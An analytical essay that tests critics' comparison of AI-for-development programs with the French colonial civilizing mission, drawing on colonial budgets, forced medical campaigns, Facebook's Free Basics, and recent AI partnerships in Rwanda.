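# The civilizing mission analogy in critiques of AI-for-development programs

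## What the critics claim

The civilizing mission (in French, *mission civilisatrice*) was the doctrine that a people claiming a higher civilization had a duty, and so a right, to rule other peoples and improve them. European powers used it to justify much of their colonial rule. Five of its features matter for the comparison with AI. It ranked peoples and let outsiders define what the ruled needed. The rulers did not ask for consent. The ruled bore the burdens while the rulers profited, and nobody set a date for the tutelage to end.

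AI-for-development programs use artificial intelligence for goals such as health, schooling, farming or aid in poorer countries, usually with foreign money or technology. Many are labeled "AI for Good", a term that companies, charities and UN bodies use for AI projects with social aims. It is also the name of a yearly UN summit. In *Giving by Taking Away*, Magalhães and Couldry (2021) cite a count of academic papers on AI for social good that rose from 18 in 2008 to 246 in 2019, and mention projects as different as diagnosing crop disease and "empowering" refugees.

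Some critics hold that AI-for-development programs repeat the civilizing mission with new tools. The best-known texts accuse different parties of different things, and only some of them use the phrase "civilizing mission."

### Deciding what other people need

Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in computer science in Dublin, wrote the text that deals most directly with Africa, *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020). She uses "algorithmic colonization" to mean corporate control of a society's digital systems, which are presented as solutions to its problems. Her first example is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was mapping population density across most of Africa using satellite images, population data and computer vision (software that picks out objects in pictures). The justifications for the project included creating knowledge about where Africans live, "connecting the unconnected"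 and humanitarian aid.

Birhane objects that Facebook gave itself the authority to decide what counts as legitimate knowledge about the continent's population, and assumed that the people there were available for data extraction. She does not dispute the map's accuracy. She takes the pattern from Shoshana Zuboff, who describes conquest in three phases. Without ever asking permission, the invader invents a legal justification, declares a claim to territory, and then builds the institutions that make the claim a fact.

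Birhane writes that many Africans recognize the language of the colonizers in such talk: "we know what these people need", followed by a promise of rescue and an expectation of gratitude. She is paraphrasing here, not quoting a colonial official or anyone at Facebook, and she offers no survey of how Africans heard the announcement. The line does capture one feature of the civilizing mission, which is that an outsider defines the need.

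Her second charge is that imported software may misjudge local problems because it is built around Western assumptions, and that it stunts local production. As a medical parallel to the first problem, she cites a comparative study which found that mammograms, a success in rich countries, are not an effective way to cut breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments open to them. On local production, she says that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, a figure she takes from a web page about "digital colonialism", and that Nigerian developers mostly write add-ons to foreign packages. The figure shows dependence, but she doesn't settle whether imports caused it or filled an existing gap.

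Birhane limits the claim in ways that are easy to overlook. She writes that corporate agendas drive algorithmic colonialism through infrastructure, whereas governments drove traditional colonialism by brute force, although she calls the line between company and state fuzzy. She says outright that she rejects the business model of the big technology monopolies, not AI or even AI from the West, and she praises a tool for spotting cassava disease that a Kenyan researcher and her team built. She never uses the phrase "civilizing mission", and several of her examples, such as a private camera network in Johannesburg and the Kenyan government's biometric identity scheme, are not development programs from abroad.

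Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, of the AI company DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png, of Oxford, came to development by way of theory. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, start from coloniality, meaning patterns of power and ranking that began under colonial rule and outlast it. They follow the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who located this power in the control of authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Then they name five "sites" where they see it in AI:

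- algorithmic decision systems, such as predictive policing;
- "ghost work", the badly paid labelling of the data that AI systems learn from;
- beta-testing, the trial of unfinished systems on people with weak legal protection (the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, with later use in the US and Britain in mind);
- national policies and AI governance, where richer countries write most of the rules;
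- international social development, which takes in AI for Good.

In a passage on development only a few paragraphs long, they attribute the failure of development projects to paternalism (deciding what is good for other people without their say), technological solutionism (treating a social or political problem as something a device can fix) and predatory inclusion (bringing people into a system on terms that harm them). They rely there on earlier critiques of computing for development and examine no failed project, so the passage is better read as a diagnosis to test than as a finding. They propose that developers design systems together with the communities concerned, and they call for "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the periphery. They do not use the phrase "civilizing mission" in their argument, and the closest they come is a call to move from "technological benevolence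 and paternalism towards solidarity".

In 2024 Shamira Ahmed, a policy fellow at the European University Institute, applied a blunter term for the attitude they describe to AI. The term is "white saviour", meaning a Westerner who poses as the rescuer of non-Western people and overlooks what they can do for themselves. *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance* focuses more on regulation than on programs. Ahmed argues that Western countries export their rules as a gold standard, and that the countries that copy them continue to rely on outside expertise. Ahmed mentions aid only briefly, remarking that many development organizations now paying for digital infrastructure keep "an inherent colonial culture", but names none of them. Ahmed is more pointed about South Africa, describing members of a privileged minority with generous funding who present themselves abroad as the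 voice of African people. This example does not fit a simple division between Western saviours and Africans.

### The phrase itself

Ulises Mejias and Nick Couldry, both scholars of communication, do use the phrase. Mejias and Couldry (2024), in *Data Grab*, call one chapter "Data's New Civilising Mission". Their larger subject is data colonialism, a social order built on taking data from human life, which they regard as a new stage of colonialism. They list six similarities between the old kind and the new:

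1. Both treat the world's resources as simply there for the taking, land and labour then, human life in the form of data now.
2. Both build a social and economic order that locks the taking in.
3. States and corporations do the work together.
4. Both damage the environment, today through mining and through the energy and water that data centres use.
5. Both divide an extracting elite from a large population of exploited labour.
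6. Both disguise the taking with "civilising" narratives, or alibis.

In discussing consent, Mejias and Couldry compare the terms of service that internet users accept without reading to the *Requerimiento* of 1513. Spanish conquistadors read this demand for submission aloud in Spanish to peoples of the Americas who did not speak the language.

The sixth item is the civilizing mission itself, which the critics define a little differently from the doctrine of a duty to rule. They describe it as an imposed worldview, supported by Christianity and Western science, that dismissed all alternatives and hid what the colonized had contributed. Their example is electricity in the Madras Presidency of British India. The grid lit public spaces, supplied hospitals and advertised colonial rule, but it also powered weapons factories and electrified prison fences.

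According to Mejias and Couldry, today's narratives are that data extraction makes life convenient, that platforms connect people, and that AI is smarter than humans. Mavrlja (2024), reviewing their book in *Mejias and Couldry's Data Grab*, picks out some of the sales language they discuss: a safer home, contact with loved ones, a higher quality of life. These pitches are aimed at consumers anywhere, in London as much as in Lagos. The narrative about connection is the most relevant to development. Mejias and Couldry ask whether Facebook could have taken on internet infrastructure for more than thirty African countries without such a narrative.

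Data colonialism, as its theorists describe it, can happen wherever there are human lives to record, and this breadth makes the argument hard to apply to aid. The civilizing mission ranked peoples, with some meant to rule and others to learn. If everybody is among the colonized, the ranking has to come from somewhere else. Mejias and Couldry find it in the racial and global inequalities that historical colonialism left behind and that, they say, data extraction makes worse. That may well be right, but it is a claim about effects and doesn't show that a company selling convenience thinks of its customers as a lower people.

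The journalist Karen Hao also uses the phrase, but applies it more narrowly, to AI companies. The second chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao's history of the company OpenAI, is titled "A Civilizing Mission". Hao explained the idea in an interview with Kuo (2025), *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*. Hao argues that AI companies resemble empires because they take resources that are not theirs, exploit labour, control the production of knowledge and cast their rivals as evil empires, and that they believe they have the moral and scientific clarity to bring modernity to everyone. In another interview, Bianet's *Behind the scenes of the empire of AI*, Hao likens OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting all humanity to the old empires' promise of progress.

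In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, the book's prologue, Hao writes about people in poorer countries mainly as suppliers, such as Kenyans and Colombians who label data and Chileans who worry about the water that data centres consume. None of these examples concerns clinics or schools.

### How the comparison reaches aid programs

The writers who use the phrase mostly discuss technology companies and the whole world, while those who discuss Africa and development don't use it. Two 2021 articles, both co-written by Couldry, help connect these two groups of criticism.

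Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, mention "AI for Social Good" once, alongside Big Data, as a discourse to be interpreted in light of five centuries of attempts to justify the unequal distribution of the world's resources. They also discuss Mirca Madianou, whose term "technocolonialism" covers the data practices of humanitarian agencies. Of the critics in this group, Madianou is the closest to aid work. Magalhães and Couldry summarize her argument that agencies may extract data about refugees to justify the funding of aid projects, and not necessarily to help the refugees.

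Magalhães and Couldry examined 18 projects and initiatives that Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Amazon or IBM ran or supported, using the companies' web pages, reports and patent applications. They concluded that the companies treat social good as datafied, probabilistic and profitable. "Datafied" means that the good a project can do seems to grow with the amount and detail of the data it gathers. In a report on applicants to its 2018 funding competition, for instance, Google described vulnerable people's sensitivity about privacy as one of the difficulties in collecting data from them, though it also told organizations to consider privacy and security risks. Magalhães and Couldry acknowledge that they relied on the companies' self-descriptions and could not check them. Their study provides good evidence of how these firms think about doing good, but little evidence of what happened to the people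 the projects were meant to help.

The analogy between AI-for-development programs and the civilizing mission is partly a composite. Mejias and Couldry supply the phrase, Birhane the African setting, Mohamed and colleagues the charge of paternalism, and Magalhães and Couldry the corporate projects. Combining sources this way is legitimate, but evidence for one part doesn't automatically support the others. Even if OpenAI does use the language of empire, a health ministry's chatbot backed by a foreign donor might be very different.

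Birhane has since come closer to joining the parts herself. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, she criticizes "AI for good", relying less on rhetoric and more on evidence than before. She argues that ending hunger or widening access to schooling takes political will and negotiation, which tools don't supply, and that the tools are built from data that encode inequality. She also says that companies advertising their social-good work help to power wars and environmental destruction, and that the label lets them deflect criticism. She would drop the term, support small community projects that never use it, and have governments demand sound empirical evidence of benefit before they adopt anything.

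She grants that some people may gain access to the internet or to services, but says she suspects there will be deeper damage that takes a while to show. By her own standard, that forecast needs evidence as much as the companies' promises do.

### Is "colonialism" the right word?

Some of the sharpest doubts come from people who share the critics' politics. In *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued that decolonization means giving back Indigenous land and life, and that scholars make the word meaningless when they use it for other reforms. They were not writing about AI, but their complaint could easily apply to "decolonial AI", which returns no land. Mohamed and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing territorial decolonization from structural decolonization, which undoes colonial patterns in economics, language and thought. They claim to be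 doing only the second, though Tuck and Yang would be unlikely to accept the distinction.

Couldry and Mejias, by contrast, deny that they are using a metaphor. Other scholars had proposed data colonialism as a metaphor in 2016, but Couldry and Mejias insist that it is a real appropriation of resources, on a par with the original seizure of land. Yet in *Data Grab* they also say that to compare is not necessarily to equate, and that Google will not enslave anyone. The two positions are just about compatible, since a new stage of colonialism could differ from earlier ones, as plantation colonies differed from settler colonies. But the stronger claim requires them to say what makes both the seizure of land and the appropriation of data colonialism, and the argument here centers on violence.

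Segura and Waisbord, two critics of Couldry and Mejias's thesis, objected that data practices lack the brutal physical violence of colonial rule, and that "data extractivism" would describe them well enough. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial methods always varied. They define colonialism as a claim by a few to the world's resources, backed by a worldview passed off as universal reason. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, disputes that the violence is absent, because police forces and armies use AI, and a government that can locate, classify and jail people more efficiently is doing them violence. This argument applies to surveillance, but much less to an app that diagnoses sick cassava. Hao concedes that the empires of AI do not practise the same overt brutality.

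Stretching the definition of colonialism also has drawbacks. Couldry and Mejias report an objection from the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who warned of a "neocolonialism pitfall" in which any unequal relation between countries counts as colonial and former colonies appear only as victims.

In *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, an admiring review of *Data Grab*, the Yale legal scholar Arun (2025) finds the comparison with land misleading because it suggests that data exists in raw form until somebody takes it. Arun points out that people make datasets by sorting other people into categories, and suggests that the harm is less like stealing a community's oil than like rebuilding a seafaring town without piers. Mejias and Couldry themselves acknowledge another difference from land, which is that any number of parties can use the same data repeatedly.

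Arun's version seems to fit development programs better. A farmer whose records go into a model keeps the farm but may lose a say in how the program classifies people and what it treats as the problem. This loss is close to Birhane's original complaint about the map.

Mollema also applies the criticism to the critics' own remedy, reverse tutelage, in which the centre learns from the periphery. It keeps the picture of a North that "allows" the South to take part, and so risks repeating the story of Western beneficence that it was supposed to replace. Mollema would still keep the idea, because the people who live with a system are the first to notice what goes wrong with it, and would extend it to affected groups everywhere, including those inside rich countries. In work that Mollema cites, Birhane and several co-authors gave a related warning in 2022 that industry can co-opt participation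 and that participation cannot replace democratic decisions.

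## What the civilizing mission was in practice

The civilizing mission was a working doctrine as well as the alibi that Mejias and Couldry describe. French politicians argued for it in parliament, governors acted on it, and colonial budgets show how much money France spent on it. France gave the doctrine its name, and France's African colonies left detailed records.

### Ferry's step from duty to right

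On 28 July 1885 Jules Ferry, a former prime minister, defended colonial expansion in the French Chamber of Deputies during a debate on funding an expedition to Madagascar. The French text is dated July 1885, and The Spectator reported the debate on 1 August 1885, although an English sourcebook version, *On French Colonial Expansion*, gives the date as 28 March 1884.

In *Les fondements de la politique coloniale*, Ferry gave economic, civilizing and patriotic reasons for having colonies. He began with trade, saying that French industry needed export markets because Germany was putting up tariffs and the United States had turned protectionist. The patriotic case rested partly on coal. In *Defending Conquest*, a longer English version of the same text, Ferry explained that a warship could carry no more than fourteen days' supply and needed ports along its route. He said that France would never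 leave two such ports in Madagascar.

Ferry made the civilizing argument between his arguments about trade and the navy, in answer to a taunt from the deputy Camille Pelletan. Pelletan had asked what sort of civilization arrives by cannon fire, and whether these peoples, masters in their own homes, had ever called for the French. Ferry replied that superior races have a right over inferior ones. When the far left protested, he repeated the claim and said that superior races have this right because they have a duty to civilize inferior ones.

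A duty to help people doesn't normally include a right to rule them. A doctor may have a duty to treat patients, but they can still refuse. Ferry's step from duty to right works only if the people concerned are unfit to judge their own good, a premise that came from the ranking of races.

Deputies objected at once. Jules Maigne shouted that Ferry was saying this in the country that had proclaimed the rights of man. Ferry answered that if the declaration had been written for the Black people of equatorial Africa, his critics had no right to impose trade on them either, since they had not asked for it. Maigne retorted that proposing trade was different from imposing it.

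Some of Ferry's opponents admired the explorer Pierre de Brazza, who had won influence in equatorial Africa without fighting. In the extracts printed in Histoire coloniale et postcoloniale's *Quand Jules Ferry et Clemenceau s'opposaient sur la question coloniale* (2003), Ferry asks these opponents what they would do if the local people attacked Brazza's stations. He says they would resist by force and then impose a protectorate for their own safety. On this view, even a peaceful mission leads to rule. Ferry also claims that conquest had brought more justice and order to North Africa and India, and that the European powers had just bound themselves at the Berlin conference to fight the slave trade.

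Georges Clemenceau, who had interjected that the claim about India was very doubtful, replied at length on 30 July. He said he had grown wary of talk about inferior races since German scholars had proved "scientifically" that France was bound to lose its war with Germany because the French were the inferior race. He denied that superior nations had any right against inferior ones, and said that calling conquest civilization added hypocrisy to violence. But he still ranked peoples to some degree, describing the victims as "rudimentary" civilizations. The Chamber approved the money by 291 votes to 142.

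### Subjects and citizens

By 1914 France had the largest empire in African history, but *France, Africa, and the First World War* (Andrew and Kanya-Forstner, 1978) describes it as of only trivial interest to the French public and governments. This left many decisions to officials in the colonies.

*A Mission to Civilize* (Conklin 1997) follows the governors general of French West Africa, a federation of eight colonies, from 1895 to 1930. In the 1890s they invoked civilization against slavery and aristocratic rule, which they called "feudal" and attacked in terms borrowed from the French Revolution. In the 1920s local administrators used the same ideas to defend forced labour, arguing that it taught the "lazy" African a work ethic and that this made up for his loss of freedom. Conklin argues that after revolts in West Africa and a conservative turn in France, the governors came to respect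 the "feudal" chiefs they had despised and reinstated them as a means of control.

It is hard to tell how far the French acted from belief and how far from self-interest. Attacking aristocrats removed rivals to French power, and forced labour built roads cheaply. But Conklin argues that the ideas had a decisive effect on policy, and the campaign against slavery is hard to explain if the doctrine was only a cover for extraction. In each case, the French decided what counted as civilized.

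Most people in French West Africa were French subjects but not citizens. Under rules known as the *indigénat*, administrators could fine or jail subjects without trial. People from four old towns in Senegal (Dakar, Gorée, Rufisque and Saint-Louis) were an exception. Cogneau and Mo (2024), in *Enforcing Colonial Rule*, note that they held a kind of French citizenship and owed the same taxes as Europeans.

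Some Africans used the doctrine's promises to challenge its limits, and those promises gave them a stronger basis for doing so than a doctrine of plain conquest would have. Blaise Diagne, whom the four towns elected to the Chamber in 1914, argued that men who owed France military service had to be its citizens, and a 1916 law confirmed this for the towns. In 1946 African deputies, including Félix Houphouët-Boigny and Lamine Guèye, persuaded parliament to abolish forced labour and extend citizenship to the rest of the empire. Maigne had argued on the same grounds sixty years earlier that a declaration of universal rights has no exception for equatorial Africa.

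Meanwhile, administrators were good at conscripting men and collecting taxes. Cogneau and Mo compiled district records of conscription and head tax in six of the colonies from 1919 to 1949. Officials nearly always met their targets for recruits, and they collected more than 80% of the head tax they could expect. The tax was a fixed sum per person, so it fell hardest on the poor. Cogneau and Mo also cite an estimate of 20 million days of civilian forced labour in 1925, or 8.5 days for each eligible man. Administrators avoided steep tax rises in districts that already paid a lot, because such rises brought protests, but they made no allowance for a severe drought in 1938.

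### Who paid

In 2005 the French parliament passed a law (soon amended) that required school textbooks to recognize the positive role of colonization. Defenders of that view said French taxpayers had made sacrifices to build schools, hospitals and railways overseas. The economist Elise Huillery checked this claim against the budgets.

In *The Black Man's Burden*, Huillery (2014) found that colonizing French West Africa took 0.29% of French public spending, with 0.24 points going to the military and central administration and 0.05 to the colony's development. France supplied about 2% of the colony's public revenue. The working paper of the same title (Huillery, 2009) describes the sources, which are the accounts of the federation, of each colony, and of the separate funds for loans and public companies. Huillery subtracted payments from West Africa to France and kept subsidies apart from loans,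 which the colonies repaid. The 2014 version added military costs.

According to the article's introduction, quoted in the blog post *Africans Covered 98% of the Cost of Administering Colonial French West Africa*, the spending shares are averages for 1844 to 1957, the revenue figure covers 1907 to 1957, and conquest and "pacification" alone made up 80% of the cost.

Of every 10,000 francs the French state spent, 29 went to French West Africa. About 23 of those paid for military operations and fewer than 5 for development. Of every 100 francs the colonial government received, about 98 came from the colony. After French taxpayers paid for the conquest, West Africans paid for the government that followed, including the teachers and doctors whom defenders of empire cite as France's gift.

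A French law of 1900 had made this official policy by requiring colonies to meet their own running costs. The government was expensive for a poor population to support because French officials drew French salaries plus an allowance for living abroad. Eight governors with their staffs and about 120 district administrators absorbed more than 13% of local public spending. Little was left for anything else. Huillery's earlier paper reports an average of only 1,000 teachers and 300 schools between 1907 and 1956, in a federation that had around 13 million people in 1920. According to that paper, money from France made up only 5.7% of public revenue, even with loans and cash advances added to the subsidies.

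Because West Africa might have been a neglected part of the empire, *Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024), which Huillery co-wrote, extends the count to colonies that make up 21 present-day countries. It measures costs against French GDP, so its percentages are not directly comparable with Huillery's earlier ones. From 1833 to 1962, the empire cost France 1.3% of GDP, and 82% of that was military. The paper's figure for development aid is an upper limit because it counts all the colonies' outstanding debts at independence as unpaid.

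| Period | Total French spending on the empire (% of French GDP) | Development aid (% of French GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–1869 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1870–1919 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 1920–1939 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 1946–1962 | 3.18 | 0.58 |

The last row is the defenders' best evidence. Aid after 1946 was about as large a share of GDP as French aid is today, and a new investment fund initially gave West and Equatorial Africa subsidies worth up to 10% of their GDP. But the money came when independence movements were already threatening French rule, and France spent far more on fighting them. The aid also did not go mainly to the poorest colonies. Algeria, one of the richest colonies and home to many French settlers, received half of it, while Indochina paid more into the French budget than it received in civil subsidies for most of the period.

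Most French colonies imported more than they exported, and Cogneau and colleagues also found that French military spending covered the difference. Military spending inside the colonies averaged 6.7% of their GDP, against a trade deficit of 5.1% and civil subsidies of 1.9%. This contradicts the historian Jacques Marseille, who inferred from the trade deficits in 1984 that France must have been making generous transfers to its colonies.

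It is less clear how much the rulers gained. Cogneau and colleagues estimate that private money flowed out of the colonies at an average of 4.5% of colonial GDP, but they calculate this figure as whatever the other payments leave unexplained. It is clearer that settlers, officials and firms profited than that French taxpayers did. In North Africa in 1925, European settlers made up 9% of the population and received 49% of the income. Trading companies also gained. *Measuring extractive institutions*, a study of prices in French Africa, finds that African producers received only a small fraction of what a competitive market would have paid them.

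### Medicine by force

Between 1921 and 1956, the French ran campaigns in Cameroon and French Equatorial Africa against sleeping sickness, a fatal disease spread by tsetse flies. Of all colonial programs, these arguably had the strongest claim to be humanitarian work. Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, attribute them partly to humanitarian concern, but also to worry about the labour supply and to scientific rivalry between empires.

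Mobile teams led by a French military doctor went from village to village and forced people, often at gunpoint, to undergo neck examinations, blood tests and spinal taps. In 1928 they examined 663,971 people in Cameroon and diagnosed 17% of them with sleeping sickness. An early treatment was atoxyl, an arsenic compound whose effective dose was close to the lethal one. It blinded up to 20% of patients, and the teams gave it even to people not known to be ill. It worked in the first stage of the disease but could hasten death in the second, and doctors often could not tell the stages apart. The French kept using atoxyl well into the 1930s, about a decade after other colonial powers had dropped it, because it was cheap and easy to handle.

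Later the teams injected whole villages with Lomidine, which they believed would prevent infection. Doctors considered it too dangerous for Europeans. It sometimes caused gangrene and death, and it turned out not to prevent the disease. In his history of the drug, which the web page *Thought Provokers* quotes, Guillaume Lachenal counts more than ten million injections in Africa.

Lowes and Montero tested whether these campaigns still affect how people regard medicine. They digitized over thirty years of military records to find how often the teams had visited each area, then compared the areas using recent health surveys. Where teams had visited in 15 different years, the share of nine standard vaccines that children had received was 5.8 percentage points lower, against an average of about half. People there were also 5.4 points more likely to refuse a free finger-prick test for anaemia or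 HIV. The refusal rate across the whole sample was only 4.8%.

The teams might have gone more often to places that were already suspicious of outsiders. To address this, Lowes and Montero used a measure of how much better the soil suited cassava than millet. Growing cassava brings people into contact with tsetse flies, so places with such soil received more visits for reasons unrelated to trust. This method gave larger effects, of 12.5 and 8.2 points. The same soil measure predicted nothing across the border in former British Cameroon, where the French campaigns never went.

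Refusing a blood test is an imperfect measure of mistrust, since some people may fear the result. But the pattern holds for anaemia tests as well as HIV tests, and people from heavily visited areas trust their neighbours, police and local government no less than others. World Bank health projects have also done worse in these areas, though the Bank's other projects have not. Forced treatment seems to have made later, better medicine harder to deliver.

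### Electricity in Madras

The power grid of colonial Madras, which Mejias and Couldry use as a precedent for today's technology, is a milder case. Nobody was made to accept electricity by armed force, and Indians had their own plans for it. *Electricity, politics and regional economic imbalance in Madras Presidency, 1900-1947* (2010) describes how the colonial government's economic and political priorities clashed with what Indians wanted from the system, and how this conflict influenced its development. Indian politicians and engineers also disagreed among themselves.

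Other histories give less support to the idea of a master plan. *Colonialism and the development of electricity*, by Srinivasa Rao and John Lourdusamy, gives weight to law, the environment and the two world wars as well as to politics. *Structures of Power*, a study of electrification across British India, finds that provinces differed in fuel, ownership and use, and that no single logic of colonial government explains these differences. Madras is decent evidence that a foreign government could put its own priorities ahead of local ones, but weaker evidence that the technology was a tool of domination from the start.

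### Five features in two empires

Four of the civilizing mission's five features are logically connected in Ferry's argument. The first is the **ranking of peoples**. If a lower-ranked people can't judge its own good, somebody else must do so (**needs defined by outsiders**), its refusal carries no weight (**rule without consent**), and it can't decide when its tutelage ends (**tutelage with no end date**). The fifth feature, **costs borne by the ruled while rulers profit**, doesn't follow from the doctrine. Ferry presented civilizing as a duty that Europeans performed generously, so the evidence of who paid comes from the budgets rather than from his argument.

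British practice differed most from French practice in its use of coercion. Cogneau and Mo note that Britain filled its African armies with volunteers while France conscripted, and that Britain gave up on a head or hut tax in the Gold Coast and Nigeria. In Sierra Leone, however, it fought a war in 1898 to impose one. Men in the Gold Coast could refuse to join the army but had no say in who governed them, whereas France also conscripted its own citizens, who could vote against the government that did so.

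Lowes and Montero note that the British concentrated on controlling the environment in which sleeping sickness spread, while the French treated individuals. The British approach was easier on patients, but colonial interests still determined its priorities. Lang argues in *Sleeping Sickness Epidemic in British Southern Cameroons 1922-1961* that health campaigns there responded to crises that threatened colonial aims and were not part of any long-term plan for health.

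Cogneau and colleagues find that the drain of money from the French colonies was comparable to the drain from India, once they account for who paid for the military. Without that adjustment, the British record can look worse, because India paid for its own military out of local revenue, whereas French taxpayers bore most of the military cost of their empire.

The two empires also described the end of tutelage differently. In 1917 Britain promised India gradual progress towards responsible government within the empire, without giving a date. French colonial officials meeting at Brazzaville in 1944 recommended social reforms and more African representation, but they ruled out self-government, even in the distant future, citing the aims of France's work of civilization.

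## How AI-for-development programs are run

Today's larger AI programs usually have a fixed term or a target date, unlike the tutelage that French officials defended at Brazzaville. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, signed a three-year agreement with Rwanda, and the Gates Foundation and OpenAI want to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028. But a program can finish on time and still leave a ministry dependent on its supplier. It may also be unclear who chose the problem and whether the people affected could have refused the solution.

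The cases below are a small, selected group. Most of their funding is American, and nearly all of them drew objections, which is why so much has been published about them. They can show how a practice works but not how common it is, and small projects run by universities or district health offices may be quite different.

### Facebook's maps and Free Basics

Birhane criticizes population maps that Facebook made with researchers at Columbia University, originally to plan internet connections. The partners published the maps for free, and aid agencies began using them. According to Facebook, the Red Cross used the map of Malawi in a measles and rubella vaccination campaign. The map showed 97% of the land as uninhabited, so 3,000 volunteers could focus on the rest, and they visited 100,000 houses in three days.

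Nobody asked the people in the mapped houses whether they wanted to be on the map, so Birhane's complaint about authority applies to the mapping. It does not apply in the same way to the vaccination campaign, because health workers chose the campaign's purpose and could have used another map. Anyone can also keep a copy of the files, although new versions depend on the company.

Free Basics was more openly commercial. It contained no AI, but critics treat it as a forerunner of today's programs. Facebook launched it in Zambia in 2014, under the name Internet.org, as an app that let people use Facebook and a few other sites without paying for data. Phone companies covered the cost, hoping users would go on to buy more. *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development* (Iazzolino and Stremlau, 2024) quotes a technology executive who said the goal of such schemes was to "provide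 a more stable platform to access their services".

India's telecoms regulator had Facebook's Free Basics service suspended in December 2015 while it asked the public whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for different websites. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, compared Free Basics to public libraries and hospitals in an Indian newspaper and asked who could be against it. He said that half of people who first went online through it were paying for full access within 30 days. Facebook also prompted its users to send the regulator ready-made messages of support, and the regulator complained that the company was turning the consultation into an orchestrated opinion poll.

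On 8 February 2016 the regulator barred operators from pricing data according to its content. It reasoned that most Indians were not yet online, so an operator that picked the free sites would shape their whole experience of the internet. Facebook withdrew the service from India within days. Marc Andreessen, an investor who sat on Facebook's board, came closer than almost anyone connected with such programs to defending colonial rule outright. He wrote on Twitter that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for Indians for decades, and asked why they should stop now. Zuckerberg disowned the remark and Andreessen apologized.

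Most African governments raised no objection to Free Basics. Toussaint Nothias's *Access Granted* (2020) found the service in about thirty African countries and attributed the lack of resistance partly to Facebook's courting of African digital-rights groups and partly to those groups' more pressing fights against government internet shutdowns. *Free Basics in Real Life* (2017), by the citizen-media network Global Voices, tested the app in six countries, including Ghana and Kenya, and found that it served local languages badly and carried few of the sites people there wanted.

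Egypt stopped the service at the end of 2015. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Facebook had refused to let the government spy on users. If they were right, stopping the service protected Egyptians less than allowing it would have. In India, a regulator rejected the service after months of public argument.

### Clinics and ministries in Rwanda

The clinics project, Horizon1000, started in Rwanda in January 2026. According to GeekWire, its tools are intended to assist health workers, not replace them, with patient intake, triage, follow-up, referrals and medical information in local languages. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes the company's role as "supporting African leadership and medical experts with resources and technical expertise". The two funders have committed $50 million, or $50,000 per clinic, partly as technology and technical support instead of cash.

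Anthropic's agreement, signed in February 2026, covers more of the state. The company will support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and deaths in childbirth. Government programmers get Claude, training and credits (prepaid use of the company's models). The agreement also includes an earlier education deal, with 2,000 Claude licences for teachers. Anthropic (2025) announced that, under that deal, two Rwandan ministries would work with the African training company ALX to deploy Chidi, a learning companion that runs on Claude.

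These needs are real, and Rwanda has set its own goals for meeting them. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, reports that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 patients, less than a quarter of the World Health Organization's threshold for a shortage. Rwanda set itself a target of eliminating cervical cancer by 2027. The government's *Rwanda National AI Policy* (2023) had already made AI skills and the use of AI in public services national priorities. Paula Ingabire, the minister responsible for technology, said the goal of the Anthropic agreement was to design and deploy AI nationally "with an emphasis on our context".

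The terms are harder to defend than the aims. Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government*, notes that the agreement is non-binding and that no parliament, international body or citizens' group had to review it. The ministry will still find it hard to switch once programmers have built health systems around one company's model. Sofi asks who would be accountable if Anthropic retired the model, raised its prices or changed how it handles data.

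Rwandan officials told The New Times that the agreement strengthens safeguards on safety, data protection and ethical use (*Rwanda–Anthropic AI deal targets health, education gains*). Rwanda passed a data protection law in 2021 and has an office to enforce it. But George points out that the public announcement leaves out how the parties will handle data, what the service will cost after the credits run out, and what rights Rwanda has if it wants to leave the agreement.

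George compares such deals to tied aid, the practice of giving poor countries money that they had to spend on the donor's goods. The OECD estimates that tying raised project costs by 15 to 30 percent. AI credits do not oblige a ministry to use only the donor's model, but they are worth nothing at any other company, and staff trained on one system have a reason to stay with it. In a separate four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, Anthropic's half consists entirely of Claude credits and technical support, while the foundation provides grants and expertise. A company sets the price of its own credits, so its gift may cost it much less than the stated sum.

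Outsiders pay for these programs at the start, whereas in French West Africa the colony paid for nearly all of its own government. The host may have to pay later, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not said in their announcements what a clinic or ministry will pay afterwards.

Funding can also stop without warning. Adegoke (2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*) observed that Horizon1000 arrived about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. The Gates Foundation has since promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop (2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*) that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions governments have cut from global health.

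Access to a model can depend on the supplier's government as well as the supplier. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut off access to two of its most powerful models over national security concerns (Whitehead 2026, *US Government Orders Anthropic to Shut Off Access to Claude Fable 5*). A ministry in Kigali would have no say in such a decision, even with a well-drafted contract with Anthropic.

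### Language technology led by Africans

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 as a volunteer network of African researchers who wanted software to work in their own languages. Wilhelmina Nekoto and dozens of co-authors described its method in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020). Speakers, translators and programmers, many without formal training in the field, gathered texts, trained translation systems and judged the results. They produced benchmarks, or shared tests of quality, for more than 30 languages, and human readers evaluated the translations for about a third of those languages.

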